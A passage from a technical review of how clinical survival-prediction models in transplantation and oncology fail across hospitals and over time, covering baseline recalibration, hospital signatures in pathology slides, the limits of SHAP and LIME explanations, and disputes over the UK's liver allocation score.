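*Predicting kidney replacement therapy, cardiovascular disease and all-cause mortality* reports a test of the existing Grams model on Chinese patients with advanced kidney disease. The C-index was between 0.656 and 0.720 for the three outcomes, but the model overestimated the risk of death. The early score for delayed graft function that Gogna and colleagues reviewed failed in the same way at one American centre.

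Developers can also create a wrong baseline themselves. Salybekov and colleagues discarded patients without graft failure until the two groups were the same size, which helps an algorithm learn from a rare event. Unless someone corrects it, a model trained this way will predict an average risk of about 50% even if only 5% of grafts fail in the period, and its AUC won't show the error.

### Differences in patients and follow-up

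Large differences in patient mix don't always make a model fail. *A Prediction Model for Risk of Death in Kidney Transplant Recipients* (Debiais-Deschamps, Raynaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cox model built from 1,566 recipients at Necker Hospital in Paris and tested on 10,951 recipients elsewhere in France, and in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United States. In the Paris group, 14% of recipients had diabetes and the average donor was 54 years old, compared with 34% and 39 years at the centres in Philadelphia and Phoenix. The paper reports good ranking and calibration in the external cohorts.

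A different patient mix can lower the C-index even when every prediction is right. Suppose hospital B has the same hazards as A, but 80% of its patients have diabetes, compared with 50% at A. Without censoring, and with ties counted as half correct, the C-index falls from 0.58 to 0.55, because more pairs consist of two patients with the same predicted risk. A different mix can also make the predictions less accurate if it includes many patients of a kind that was rare in the training data. For example, a forest trained on few donors over 70 may give an 80-year-old donor the same prediction as a 70-year-old.

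Differences in follow-up can look like differences in risk. Median follow-up was 10.4 years in the Paris group and 4.3 years in the validation cohorts. By five years, 13.6% of the Paris patients and 11.1% of the validation patients had died. These are shares of all patients, including the many validation patients with less than five years of follow-up, so a Kaplan-Meier estimate of risk in the validation cohorts would be higher than 11.1%.

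Dependent censoring has a subtler effect. Suppose the true hazard is 0.10 at both hospitals, but half of A's dying patients move to a hospice just before death, so A does not record their deaths. A's data then show a hazard of 0.05, and its model predicts 78% survival for a reference patient when the true figure is 61%. The numbers at B match those in the table, but the model is now wrong at A too. B discovers the error only because it records deaths more completely.

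### Differences in coding and treatment

Hospitals may define the same variable differently. In the Paris model, a history of psychiatric disorder multiplies the hazard of death by 2.23. Such a history was recorded for 5.8% of the Paris patients, 3.3% of the other French patients and 17.6% of the European patients with data. The recorded rate of heart valve disorders ranges from 0.8% in the European cohort to 10.9% in the French one. Differences this large are more likely to come from how doctors define and record these conditions than from differences in patients' health.

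Suppose one hospital records only severe psychiatric illness and another also counts a single episode of mild depression. At the second hospital, the model would apply the full factor of 2.23 to a patient with mild depression. If that patient's five-year risk were 10%, the model would predict 21%.

The Philadelphia and Phoenix data had no values at all for troponin, C-reactive protein or the liver enzyme GGT. Where centres did not routinely collect some of the model's variables, Debiais-Deschamps and colleagues used shortened versions of it. This is practical, but the results then apply to the shortened versions and not to the original model.

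Changes in treatment policy can alter the risk associated with a variable. The Paris model, based on transplants between 2004 and 2014, assigns a 58% higher hazard to recipients with hepatitis C antibodies. Newer drugs cure most hepatitis C infections, so the antibodies may now indicate less additional risk. The subgroups the researchers tested included patients with and without the antibodies.

Machine perfusion, which keeps a donor organ supplied with fluid outside the body, has a similar effect. Borakati and colleagues note that studies of donor liver quality either predate these machines or don't compare their models with the machines' measurements. Surgeons can now test a fatty liver on a machine before using it, so the ones they transplant may be safer than those in older training data. In kidneys, Gogna and colleagues mention one report that the 2010 score for delayed graft function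 overestimated the risk for pump-perfused organs, which its developers had excluded.

### Liver models across countries and over time

In *Machine learning-based mortality prediction models using national liver transplantation registries are feasible*, Ivanics, So and colleagues (2023) tested how well models developed in one country work in another. They predicted death within 90 days of a liver transplant, using registry data on 1,214 Canadian, 5,287 British and 59,558 American patients. The best method was ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.

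The AUC was 0.74 within Canada and 0.71 within the United States. When the researchers combined the registries, they could use only the variables that all three record, and the AUC fell to 0.68 and 0.66. They describe performance as poor overall when they applied models from one country to another. Ridge regression is a simple method, so the flexibility of machine learning can't explain this failure.

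Part of the problem was that some models were weak even on patients from their own country. In an earlier conference report, *Evaluating the Performance and External Validity of Machine Learning-Based Prediction Models* (2022), the British model had an AUC of only 0.54 on British patients, which is barely better than chance, so it had little accuracy to lose on patients from other countries.

Other liver models have performed better in new settings. Borakati and colleagues cite a neural network, trained on the UK registry, that ranked patients in Australia by 90-day mortality better than MELD-based scores did. It was designed to prioritise patients on the waiting list. Deaths before a transplant depend largely on the liver disease. Early deaths after a transplant also depend on the donor, the operation and intensive care, which may vary more between countries.

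A model can also become outdated in the region where it was developed. In *Machine Learning for Predicting 12-Month Survival after Liver Transplantation*, de Oliveira, Leal and colleagues (2026) used 7,098 transplants from the Brazilian state of São Paulo, training models on earlier transplants and testing them on later ones. This imitates real use more closely than a random split. The AUC was below 0.70 in every test period and 0.599 in the last one.

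They describe calibration as relatively stable because the Brier score stayed at about 0.18, but this is weak reassurance because a constant prediction would score only slightly worse. In their data, 26.7% of recipients died within a year, and giving everyone that predicted risk would produce a Brier score of 0.196. The models' low AUC in earlier periods also suggests that the recorded variables contain limited information about survival, so change over time can't explain the whole problem.

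The researchers excluded 293 recipients who were lost to follow-up within a year. Even if all of them died, this would distort the 26.7% estimate by only roughly three percentage points. At a hospital that loses track of a third of its patients, excluding them could make the estimate useless.

### Hospital signatures in pathology slides

Image models can learn to recognise which hospital an image came from, because laboratories use different tissue preservation methods, stain mixtures and scanners, all of which affect the image. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers, a model can improve its survival predictions by recognising that hospital's stain. This shortcut works as long as the test patients come from the same hospitals as the training patients.

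Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) showed in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that neural networks can identify which hospital supplied a slide in TCGA, the public collection used to build many slide models. The average AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer, compared with 0.623 for a network that used clinical variables instead of images. Standard methods for making stain colours more uniform lowered the average AUC, but it stayed above 0.85.

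Only two hospitals supplied data in which most breast cancer patients' disease progressed within three years. Slides from one of them, Christiana Healthcare, were also the easiest to recognise. A network that learned to recognise Christiana's slides could therefore have predicted early progression without learning anything about tumours.

To measure how much models gain from such shortcuts, Howard and colleagues compared two ways of splitting the data. One spread each hospital's patients across the training and test sets, while the other kept all of a hospital's patients in one set.

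| Prediction from TCGA slides | AUC with hospitals mixed | AUC with hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year progression-free survival, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Three-year progression-free survival, head and neck cancer | 0.614 | 0.548 |
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |

For lung cancer, the models' apparent ability to predict progression disappeared. Predictions of grade and tumour subtype, which pathologists can see on a slide, were affected much less. Separating hospitals between training and test data can also remove real biological patterns that occur in only one hospital's patients, so stains and scanners may not explain the whole drop. Still, the results are a reason to distrust any survival model tested only on a random split of TCGA.

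Later pathology foundation models have the same weakness. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten encoders on 2,000 tissue patches from five hospitals and five cancer types. A simple regression on the vectors from one encoder, Phikon-v2, identified the hospital with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

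In a larger comparison, *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) tested 20 pathology encoders on lymph node tissue. A patch's nearest neighbours identified its hospital with a balanced accuracy of 91% to 100% and tumour tissue with 93% to 99%, so the encoders' vectors contain information about both.

When tissue type and hospital conflict, it matters which has more influence on how an encoder represents a patch. For each patch, Grisi and colleagues measured the distance to similar tissue from other hospitals and to different tissue from the same hospital. With H-optimus-1, the encoder that did best in the Swedish breast cancer comparison, 22% of patches were at least as close to the different tissue from the same hospital as to the similar tissue from other hospitals. This figure ranged from 9% to 99% across the encoders.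 Encoders with lower percentages also lost less accuracy when the researchers tested them for shortcuts.

These tests involved identifying tissue or cancer type, and a survival model doesn't have to use all the information in its input. The danger is greatest when the training hospitals differ in survival. Developers can check for this before training by plotting a survival curve for each hospital.

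### What explanations catch and miss

An explanation can expose a shortcut that relies on a named variable or a recognisable part of an image. If a tabular model uses the hospital's identification number, SHAP will list it among the variables. Howard and colleagues compare the problem in slides to a network that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map of the important regions would highlight the snow, and anyone looking at it would see the mistake. Such a map could also show that a model relies on a pen mark or a scanner label at the edge of a medical image.

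Explanations can also reveal gross data errors. Suppose a Cox model has a coefficient of 0.2 for each mg/dL of creatinine, and a hospital enters a normal value as 106 µmol/L instead of the equivalent 1.2 mg/dL. Compared with a reference average of 1.2, creatinine would then add an absurd 21 to the log-hazard. The error would be less obvious in a forest, which would treat 106 like the highest creatinine in its training data. In one patient, this would look like severe kidney disease, but the same pattern in every patient would arouse suspicion. The broader definition of psychiatric illness would be harder to notice, because each patient's attribution would look normal.

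Staining affects the whole slide, so a heat map may not show its effect. In the three-patch slide used earlier, the risk score is 1.5z₁ − z₂. Suppose a hospital's stain adds 0.2 to the first number of every patch's vector and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The score rises by 0.30, from 0.68 to 0.98, which raises the predicted hazard by 35%. Replacing the tumour patch with normal tissue from the same slide still lowers the score by 0.86, because the replacement has the same stain. An analyst who uses only patches from the same patient therefore can't detect the model's reliance on the stain, however accurate the calculation.

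Howard and colleagues used a different kind of explanation, a map that placed slides close together when a network's internal descriptions of them were similar. For the network trained to identify hospitals, the map showed a clear gradient from purple to pink, the colours of the two standard stains. The network that predicted ancestry produced a similar gradient. The gradient was less clear for a network that predicted BRCA mutations, whose accuracy held up when no hospital's slides were in both the training and test data.

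The maps therefore showed the visible part of the shortcut. After colour correction, the gradient was less clear, but Christiana's slides still formed a separate group and the network could still identify hospitals. Someone relying on the map's colours might have concluded that the correction had worked. The split by hospital was stronger evidence.

De Jong and colleagues traced their classifier's errors to individual training images. The classifier gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, so those neighbours fully explain the result. When the classifier was wrong, the researchers checked which hospitals the misleading neighbours came from. With five hospitals, about 20% would have come from the patch's own hospital by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The researchers found this shortcut because they knew which hospital every image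 came from and looked for it.

For tabular models, an analyst can compare attributions between hospitals. With the earlier coefficient of 0.02 per year of donor age, and the Paris donors (average age 54) as the reference population, the mean attribution of donor age at the American centres, where donors average 39, is −0.30 on the log-hazard scale. This lowers the predicted hazard by 26%. The attribution is more informative than a comparison of average ages because it measures how much the age difference affects the predictions, but it can't establish whether the actual risk there is 26% lower.

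Comparing models fitted separately at each hospital, much as Keyl and colleagues did with German and American cancer patients, takes each hospital's outcomes into account. But the variables' effects could agree perfectly even if the baseline hazard were twice as high in one country, because doubling the baseline hazard leaves every log-hazard attribution unchanged. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because even two models trained at the same hospital can divide credit differently between correlated variables.

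Once outcomes are available, an analyst can also apply SHAP to the model's error instead of its prediction. This may show that errors are concentrated among patients with, for example, a recorded psychiatric history. The analyst also has to examine the average error, because an error that affects all patients equally changes that average, but SHAP won't attribute it to any particular variable.

### Repairing the model

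A wrong baseline is the easiest fault to correct. Suppose reference patients at hospital B contribute 1,000 patient-years of follow-up, and hospital A's model predicts 50 deaths among them but 100 occur. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is 2, so B should double the predicted cumulative hazard, which squares the predicted survival. The prediction changes from 0.78 to 0.61 for a reference patient and from 0.61 to 0.37 for a patient with diabetes, and both are now correct. With 100 deaths, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 1.6 to 2.4, so a modest number of events is enough for a useful correction. Attributions on the survival scale then need recalculating.

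Recalibrating the baseline is not enough if the variables have different effects at the new hospital. Suppose diabetes triples the hazard at B, to 0.30, instead of doubling it. With equal follow-up in patients with and without diabetes, the observed deaths are 2.67 times the number the model predicts. Multiplying every hazard by 2.67 corrects the total number of predicted deaths, but the model then predicts five-year survival of 51% for a reference patient and 26% for a patient with diabetes, when the true figures are 61% and 22%.

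*Risk-based referral model to nephrologist specialist care in Stockholm* reports that an equation for predicting kidney failure underestimated the five-year risk in every group of Swedish patients. Recalibration brought the predictions closer to the observed rates, but they were still too low.

The next step is to re-estimate the coefficients from local data. This can correct the coefficient for diabetes, but it requires more events and brings back the risk of overfitting. A small hospital can compromise by penalising changes from the original coefficients, so that they change substantially only when the local evidence is strong.

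Training on data from several hospitals from the start exposes a model to more variation, but a model that gives hospitals A and B a single baseline hazard of 0.075 predicts 69% survival for a reference patient at both, which is too low for A and too high for B. Pooling data doesn't guarantee calibration. In *International validation of a pre-transplant risk assessment tool for graft survival*, a model for children's kidney transplants, built from an international dataset of 2,475 operations, overestimated graft survival beyond the first year even in held-out patients from the same dataset.

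Giving each hospital its own baseline avoids the averaging problem. It also suits federated training, in which hospitals keep their patient records and share only model updates. The Cox loss normally compares each patient who dies with everyone still at risk. With separate baselines, it compares them only with patients at the same hospital, so each hospital can calculate its part of the loss alone and a coordinator can add up the results. Federated training makes it easier to include more hospitals, but the hospitals still have to agree on what counts as a psychiatric disorder.

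Developers of slide models can try to remove the hospital's signature from the encoder. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues found that correcting both the stain colours and the encoder's vectors did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals. Retraining the encoder looks more promising. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining ten encoders raised their average score on an index of robustness to hospital differences from 0.72 to 0.87, out of a maximum of 1.

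They checked the result on five Dutch hospitals whose data had not been used in the retraining. Before retraining, Phikon-v2's vectors grouped partly by hospital and not by whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, they grouped largely by whether it contained cancer and hardly at all by hospital. Average performance on 63 slide-level tasks, including survival prediction, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports better robustness for every encoder tested, with scores levelling off at about 0.9. Both papers present their developers' own methods. A better encoder also doesn't correct a survival model's baseline.

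Whichever repair the hospital chooses, it has to keep checking predictions against outcomes. *Validation of the kidney failure risk equation*, a study protocol, combines the ratio of observed to expected events with a calibration slope and a calibration curve across the whole range of predicted risks. It warns that a slope of 1 does not prove good calibration. For example, A's model has a slope of 1 at B because its hazard ratio for diabetes is right, but its predicted hazards are half the true ones.

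A hospital can find out that a five-year prediction is wrong before five years have passed. Among 200 reference patients at B, A's model predicts about 10 deaths in the first year, but about 19 would occur. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Some checks don't need outcomes. When a pathology laboratory buys a new scanner, it can scan the same slides on the old and new machines and compare the model's risk scores. Because the tissue and the patients are identical, any systematic difference comes from the scanning.

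## The UK liver allocation score: what a published formula did and did not reveal

A wrong baseline can also affect who gets an organ. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, has used a survival model to rank adults waiting for a liver. The model consists of ordinary Cox regressions, with no machine learning, and their variables and hazard ratios are public, so nobody needs SHAP or LIME to find out what it contains. Clinicians and patient groups have still argued for years about whom it favours, and some of its most important effects became clear only when people ran it on a whole waiting list or on artificial patients.

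### How the score ranks patients

The Transplant Benefit Score estimates how much survival a particular liver would add for a particular patient over the next five years. The methods paper for its 2021 revision, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, defines it as

score = predicted five-year survival with this liver − predicted five-year survival on the waiting list.

Each term is the area under a predicted survival curve, measured in days. A patient with 1,600 predicted days after the transplant and 300 without it scores 1,300. A patient with 1,600 and 900 scores 700 and ranks lower.

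The calculation uses 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor, according to Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. It has four models, two for patients with liver cancer and two for patients without it. In each pair, one model covers the waiting list and predicts death or removal from the list because the patient's condition has deteriorated. The other covers survival after the transplant and predicts death or graft failure.

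The score ranks patients only for livers from brain-dead donors. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a transplant centre, which chooses the recipient. Centres can also decline a liver offered to the top-ranked patient. Over the first 90 months, about half of the transplanted livers from brain-dead donors went to patients whom the score had selected by name.

### Reading the hazard ratios

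Some of the published hazard ratios are hard to interpret. In the original waiting-list model for cancer patients, the ratio for bilirubin, which rises as the liver fails, is 32,640 for each unit of its logarithm. But the model also multiplies this ratio by 0.93 for each mmol/L of sodium in the blood, so at a sodium level of 139, typical of these patients, the ratio is about 1.4. NHS Blood and Transplant warns against interpreting the main terms of an interaction separately.

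Rounding also obscures the effect of age in the original non-cancer model, which has one term for age and another for age squared, with printed hazard ratios of 0.85 and 1.00. If the unrounded second ratio is 1.001, a 60-year-old has 0.11 times the hazard of an otherwise identical 30-year-old. If it is 1.002, the 60-year-old has 1.7 times the hazard. Both values round to 1.00, so the table alone doesn't show whether older patients have a higher or lower risk.

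The bilirubin and creatinine labels also seem to be swapped between two tables for the revised model. One gives hazard ratios of 62.85 for bilirubin and 2.49 for creatinine, and the other gives 2.45 for bilirubin and 61.58 for creatinine. Even when a formula is printed correctly, the software may not match it. For eight days in September 2019, an untested software change altered how many patients received named offers.

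### Which year a new patient belongs to

The waiting-list models also include the year a patient joined the list. Among patients without cancer, those who joined in 2009 had 0.21 times the hazard of those who joined in 2006. Among cancer patients, those who joined in 2011 had 2.56 times the hazard of those who joined in 2009, and those who joined in 2012 had 0.71 times. The real risk is unlikely to have changed this much from year to year.

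The original data ended in 2012, so the models had no coefficient for a patient who joined the waiting list in 2018. The software treated new patients as if they had joined in the baseline year, which was 2006 for patients without cancer and 2009 for patients with it. The year 2006 had the highest hazard of the seven years for patients without cancer, and 2009 had the second lowest of the four years for patients with cancer. A higher hazard on the waiting list means a higher score, so both choices favoured patients without cancer.

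Suppose the software treats a cancer patient as having joined the waiting list in 2009, with a constant hazard of 0.10 per year on the list. The model predicts 1,437 days on the list and 1,600 days after a transplant, so the score is the difference, 163. If the software treats the same patient as having joined in 2011, the waiting-list prediction falls to 1,029 days and the score rises to 571.

In a companion results paper, NHS Blood and Transplant simulated how different baselines would have allocated livers from 559 donors among 1,194 patients on the waiting list between April 2018 and March 2019. The table shows six of the 14 simulations, each of which produced about 556 transplants.

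| Data for the waiting-list models | Baseline year | Livers with a cancer patient ranked first | Deaths and removals | Estimated life-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2006, or 2009 for cancer (the scheme at the time) | 26 | 49 | 4,086 |
| Original | 2012 | 30 | 49 | 4,067 |
| Original | 2006, or 2011 for cancer | 104 | 50 | 3,778 |
| Extended to 2016 | 2006, or 2009 for cancer | 15 | 51 | 4,131 |
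| Extended to 2016 | 2016 | 116 | 45 | 3,740 |
| Extended to 2016 | 2013–2016, with baseline curves from outside data | 82 | 48 | 3,886 |

The first three rows use the same models and differ only in the baseline year. Changing the year for cancer patients from 2009 to 2011 quadrupled the number of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first. Using 2012 for everyone made little difference, probably because it lowers the hazard by about 30% in both groups. With the extended data, switching from the earliest to the latest year raised the cancer patients' share from 3% to 21%. Across all 14 simulations, the share ranged from 2% to 24%, but the simulations at the extremes also differed in their data and in how they handled the year. Cancer patients made up 21% of the waiting list.

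In the table, the version that gave cancer patients the fewest livers also had the most life-years. NHS Blood and Transplant rejected it for giving cancer patients too little priority, which is a judgement about fairness as well as prediction. The life-year figures also depend on a waiting-list model from one of the other simulations, so they are not an independent measure.

### Why attributions can miss the baseline year

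If an analyst applied SHAP to the cancer model with current cancer patients as the reference population, the attribution for the year would be zero, because the software assigns them all the same year. Switching that year from 2009 to 2011 would change only the constant part of the prediction, so the other attributions wouldn't reveal a wrong choice of year, as in the earlier example of two hospitals.

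The constant still affects the ranking because patients with and without cancer compete for the same livers. An explanation of the cancer model compares one cancer patient with others, and an explanation of the non-cancer model does the same for patients without cancer, so neither includes the difference between the two baselines.

With a different reference population, an analyst would have seen a warning sign. When new patients are compared with those used to fit the original models, the published hazard ratios imply an attribution for the year of −0.35 for every new cancer patient and +0.69 for every new patient without cancer. The software was therefore multiplying the hazard by 0.71 for patients with cancer and by 2.0 for those without, relative to a typical past year. Seeing the same attribution for everyone in a group would have given the analyst reason to ask where it came from, but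 choosing a better baseline would have required other evidence.

### Too few patients after two years

NHS Blood and Transplant traced the unstable baselines to a lack of data. Most patients die, receive a liver or leave the list for another reason within two years of joining it, but the score needs a five-year survival curve. The last three years of that curve depend on the few people still waiting, who may have milder disease than those who left.

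Its statisticians therefore replaced the baseline curves with ones built from published research. For patients without cancer, they took the short-term death rate for a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease of a fixed severity and applied it daily for five years. This avoids relying on the few patients who waited a long time, but assumes that the man's disease doesn't get worse. For cancer patients, they used the survival of people with early liver cancer who seemed suitable for a transplant but never had one. The change resembles recalibration, except that the new baselines came from other studies instead of local outcomes.

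The working group recommended using these curves with newer data and fewer variables (last row of the table). NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates and baseline curves on 4 October 2022.

The post-transplant half of the score has weaknesses too. In the recommended version, its C-index is 0.60 both for patients with cancer and for those without. The original cancer model had a C-index of 0.70, but it estimated the effects of more than 30 factors from 430 transplants, so overfitting may have inflated that figure.

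### The hospital inpatient term

The published hazard ratios showed one questionable effect, that of being in hospital. In the revised waiting-list model for patients without cancer, inpatients have 0.55 times the hazard of otherwise identical outpatients (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.97). If the outpatient has a predicted 50% chance of surviving a given period without a transplant, the inpatient has a 68% chance. The post-transplant model gives inpatients a 20% higher hazard, and both effects lower an inpatient's score.

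Being in hospital is unlikely to protect someone with liver failure this much. Informative censoring is a more plausible explanation, because doctors may quickly find livers for the sickest inpatients. The statisticians used inverse probability of censoring weights, but calculated them from the same variables the survival model used, so the weights can't account for anything else doctors noticed.

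The original model had a ratio of 0.98 for inpatients, so the term had little effect before the update. The ratio of 0.55 appeared in the methods paper in November 2021, almost a year before the update. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that the inpatient effect was set to zero on 23 May 2023, after discussions in two oversight groups. Publishing a coefficient makes such a problem easier to find, but someone still has to recognise it and act.

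### Adding cancer to an artificial patient

Attia and colleagues examined the score in a letter to *The Lancet* in March 2023. They created artificial patients with chronic liver disease and calculated their scores with and without cancer. Adding cancer made a liver offer less likely, because it increased the model's prediction of how long patients would live without a transplant. The median ratio of predicted survival with cancer to survival without it was 2.08 for a small tumour, 1.49 for a large tumour and 2.07 for several tumours.

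Adding a tumour to a patient's data switches the patient from the non-cancer model to the cancer model, and the two were fitted to very different people. Cancer patients on the list usually have better liver function, with a median bilirubin of 21 µmol/L compared with 57 for other patients. The models also have different baseline years. Each model could predict reasonably well for its own group, but comparing their predictions for the same person with and without cancer could still give an absurd result, such as a tumour appearing to make liver disease less dangerous.

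Attia and colleagues also report outcomes from the scheme's first three years. Cancer patients were 1.58 times as likely as other patients to leave the list because they died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06). This is stronger evidence of a disadvantage than the results for artificial patients alone, although tumour growth could explain some of the difference.

*UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023), published in *The Lancet* in July 2023, was a response to the original letter from transplant clinicians in Leeds and London. Two people who had belonged to the working group that revised the score were on opposite sides of the dispute. Varuna Aluvihare co-signed the response, and Ian Rowe co-wrote the original letter.

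### Why older patients score higher

In 2024, researchers calculated scores for 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, using their real ages and blood results and artificial values for other variables. Disease severity was the same in older and younger patients, with a median of 56 in both groups on UKELD, the UK's severity score. Their transplant scores were very different:

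| Median, in days | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |

Almost all of the gap comes from the waiting-list model. Some older patients scored high enough to make an offer likely even though their disease was too mild to meet the usual listing criteria, while many younger patients needed very severe disease to score as high.

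The five-year limit also disadvantages younger patients. Someone who would live for 30 years with a new liver gets credit for at most five of them, so the model predicts almost the same benefit after surgery for a 30-year-old as for a 65-year-old. Changing this limit would change the purpose of the score, which is a separate issue from the accuracy of its five-year predictions.

Older patients seem to have a higher risk on the waiting list. In the year to March 2019, 7% of those aged 60 or over died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 3% of those aged 17 to 49. But these figures don't adjust for type or severity of disease, so they can't show whether a threefold difference in predicted survival is right. The researchers caution that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions less accurate.

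AI Snake Oil's *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* repeats a claim from Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, that nobody under 45 can score high enough to get priority, however ill they are. Younger patients did receive livers from brain-dead donors. In the scheme's first full year, 38% of listed patients in their forties received one, compared with 55% of those in their sixties. These figures include livers that centres gave to someone other than the highest-scoring patient, so they don't show how many younger patients would have received a liver on score alone.

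Giving cancer patients more priority widened the age gap in the simulations. Under the version recommended in 2021, 31% of patients in their forties and 63% of those in their sixties would have received a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant says the shift occurred because cancer patients are older. Nobody could have predicted the size of this side effect from one patient's attributions, because each patient's chance of a liver depends on everyone else's score.

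AI Snake Oil argues that people can understand how a system behaves without understanding how it works internally. The cancer and age findings support this, since both came from running the score on chosen patients. But explaining why the score behaved this way required the fitted models and the registry data used to fit them.

### Waiting-list deaths since 2018

In 2024, Allen, Taylor and colleagues, including statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant, defended the scheme in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They reported that waiting-list mortality fell significantly in the first two years, while survival after transplantation did not get worse. Before choosing the score, they had simulated allocating livers in a separate group of patients using the waiting-list model alone, the post-transplant model alone, and the two combined. The combined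 score did best overall on deaths and life-years.

Comparing real deaths before and after 2018 gives less direct evidence for the score, because the scheme also replaced regional allocation with a national list and either change could have reduced deaths. Surgical practice and the supply of livers may have changed too.

In the 90-month review, from October 2025, 10% to 11% of patients who joined the list in the three years to March 2017 had died or been removed because of deterioration within a year. For those who joined after the scheme began, the figure ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. Within two years of joining, the figures were 12% to 14% for the earlier group and 9% to 14% for the later one. Results on the list were therefore clearly better in some years of the scheme, but not consistently. One-year survival after transplantation didn't change significantly.

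These totals can't settle the disputes about age and cancer. Deaths could fall overall while one group waits longer, and a count of deaths doesn't include years spent too ill to work.

### The 2025 review and the situation in 2026

In April 2025, seven patient organisations objected that the weight given to each variable "is not clear" (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). They asked for the algorithm to be independently reviewed, the five-year limit to be reconsidered and quality of life to be included. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood. One patient described waiting more than three years for a liver and being unable to work by the second year.

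A formal review proposed substantial changes later that year. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a September 2025 draft, describes a simpler, need-based score that would include quality of life and would not use age as an unadjusted variable. The draft also proposed an appeals process and a tool for calculating a patient's priority. PSC Support criticised NHS Blood and Transplant for leaving some agreed changes unimplemented for more than five years.

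The review was complete by December 2025, when Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation of changes to the score. Rowe had previously published criticism of the score. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant's website still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the system for matching livers to patients.

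## What oncology and transplantation studies have concluded from SHAP and LIME

Many oncology and transplantation researchers have used SHAP or LIME attributions to draw conclusions about patients and treatments, as well as about their machine-learning models. They have to decide whether to believe each attribution. Clinicians faced the same decision when a published hazard ratio in the UK liver score implied that being in hospital protects people with liver failure.

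Ladbury, Zarinshenas and colleagues, in *Utilization of model-agnostic explainable artificial intelligence frameworks in oncology*, reviewed cancer studies published up to May 2022 and sorted them by technique, such as ranking variables or looking for thresholds. Sorting them instead by what the researchers claimed makes it easier to see which evidence is missing.

| Claim | Example | Further evidence it needs |
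|---|---|---|
| The model uses sensible variables | The main predictors are medically plausible | Tests on new patients, and a check of when and how staff recorded each variable |
| Some predictors matter more than others | Albumin is the strongest predictor | A similar ranking after retraining and in another cohort, and the model's accuracy without the variable |
| Risk changes at a particular value | Risk rises from four affected lymph nodes | An estimate of the threshold with its uncertainty, repeated in new patients |
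| A variable is a risk factor | A blood protein affects survival | Adjustment for other causes, chosen in advance |
| Doctors should change treatment | High-risk patients should have radiotherapy | A randomised trial, or an observational study designed to imitate one |

### Sensible variables and rankings

Yeo, Noh and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for 1-Year Mortality Prediction in Lung Transplant Recipients*, used an international registry to predict death within a year of a lung transplant. Of 29,364 recipients, 4,729 died in that time. A boosted-tree model with 25 pretransplant variables had an AUC of 0.958. SHAP ranked albumin first in importance. Other important variables included creatinine, bilirubin, age and pressure in the lung arteries.

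These are all plausible predictors, but the AUC is surprisingly high. *Understanding Machine Learning Applications in Lung Transplantation* (2026) lists AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.62 for models that predicted survival in 20,763 American recipients. The choice of algorithm can't explain the gap, because even logistic regression reached 0.884 on the international data. In those data, bilirubin averaged 2.0 mg/dL in patients who died and 0.6 in survivors, a very large difference for a measurement taken before surgery. Some values may date from after the operation, though confirming this would require checking the original records. SHAP would rank bilirubin highly whether the values came from before or after surgery. The boosted model also reached an AUC of 0.852 in 216 patients at a Korean hospital, so the registry's peculiarities probably don't account for all of its performance.

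The SHAP ranking was more useful for simplifying the model. When Yeo and colleagues kept only the ten highest-ranked variables, the AUC stayed at 0.958, which is direct evidence that the other 15 added little to the prediction.

They also interpreted the ranking medically, taking the last place of cystic fibrosis, the only diagnosis among the ten variables, as a sign that a patient's general health may matter more than the underlying lung disease. But diagnosis is related to age, body mass index and lung pressure, and a model can predict from those instead. The idea couldn't be tested in the Korean cohort, which had no patients with cystic fibrosis.

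Two of the ten variables, long-term steroid use and body mass index, had opposite associations with death in the two datasets. In the registry, 22.8% of the patients who died and 25.1% of the survivors had used steroids long-term. At the Korean hospital, the figures were 47.1% and 24.0%. Patients who died had a lower average body mass index than survivors in the registry and a higher one in Korea. A variable can therefore help a model predict without having a consistent effect on patients.

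Some researchers use a SHAP ranking to choose variables for a simpler model. *Interpretable machine learning prognostication of gastroenteropancreatic neuroendocrine tumors* describes a scoring chart and web calculator built from the five highest-ranked variables. The team checked the ranking on 1,000 resamples of the training data, but with a different importance measure.

*Explainable AI for Predicting Mortality Risk in Metastatic Cancer* followed its variable ranking with Kaplan-Meier and Cox analyses of the highest-ranked variables. If the ranking and these analyses used the same patients, a variable that ranked high by chance will tend to look important again, so the analyses only weakly confirm the ranking.

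### Reading a threshold off a plot

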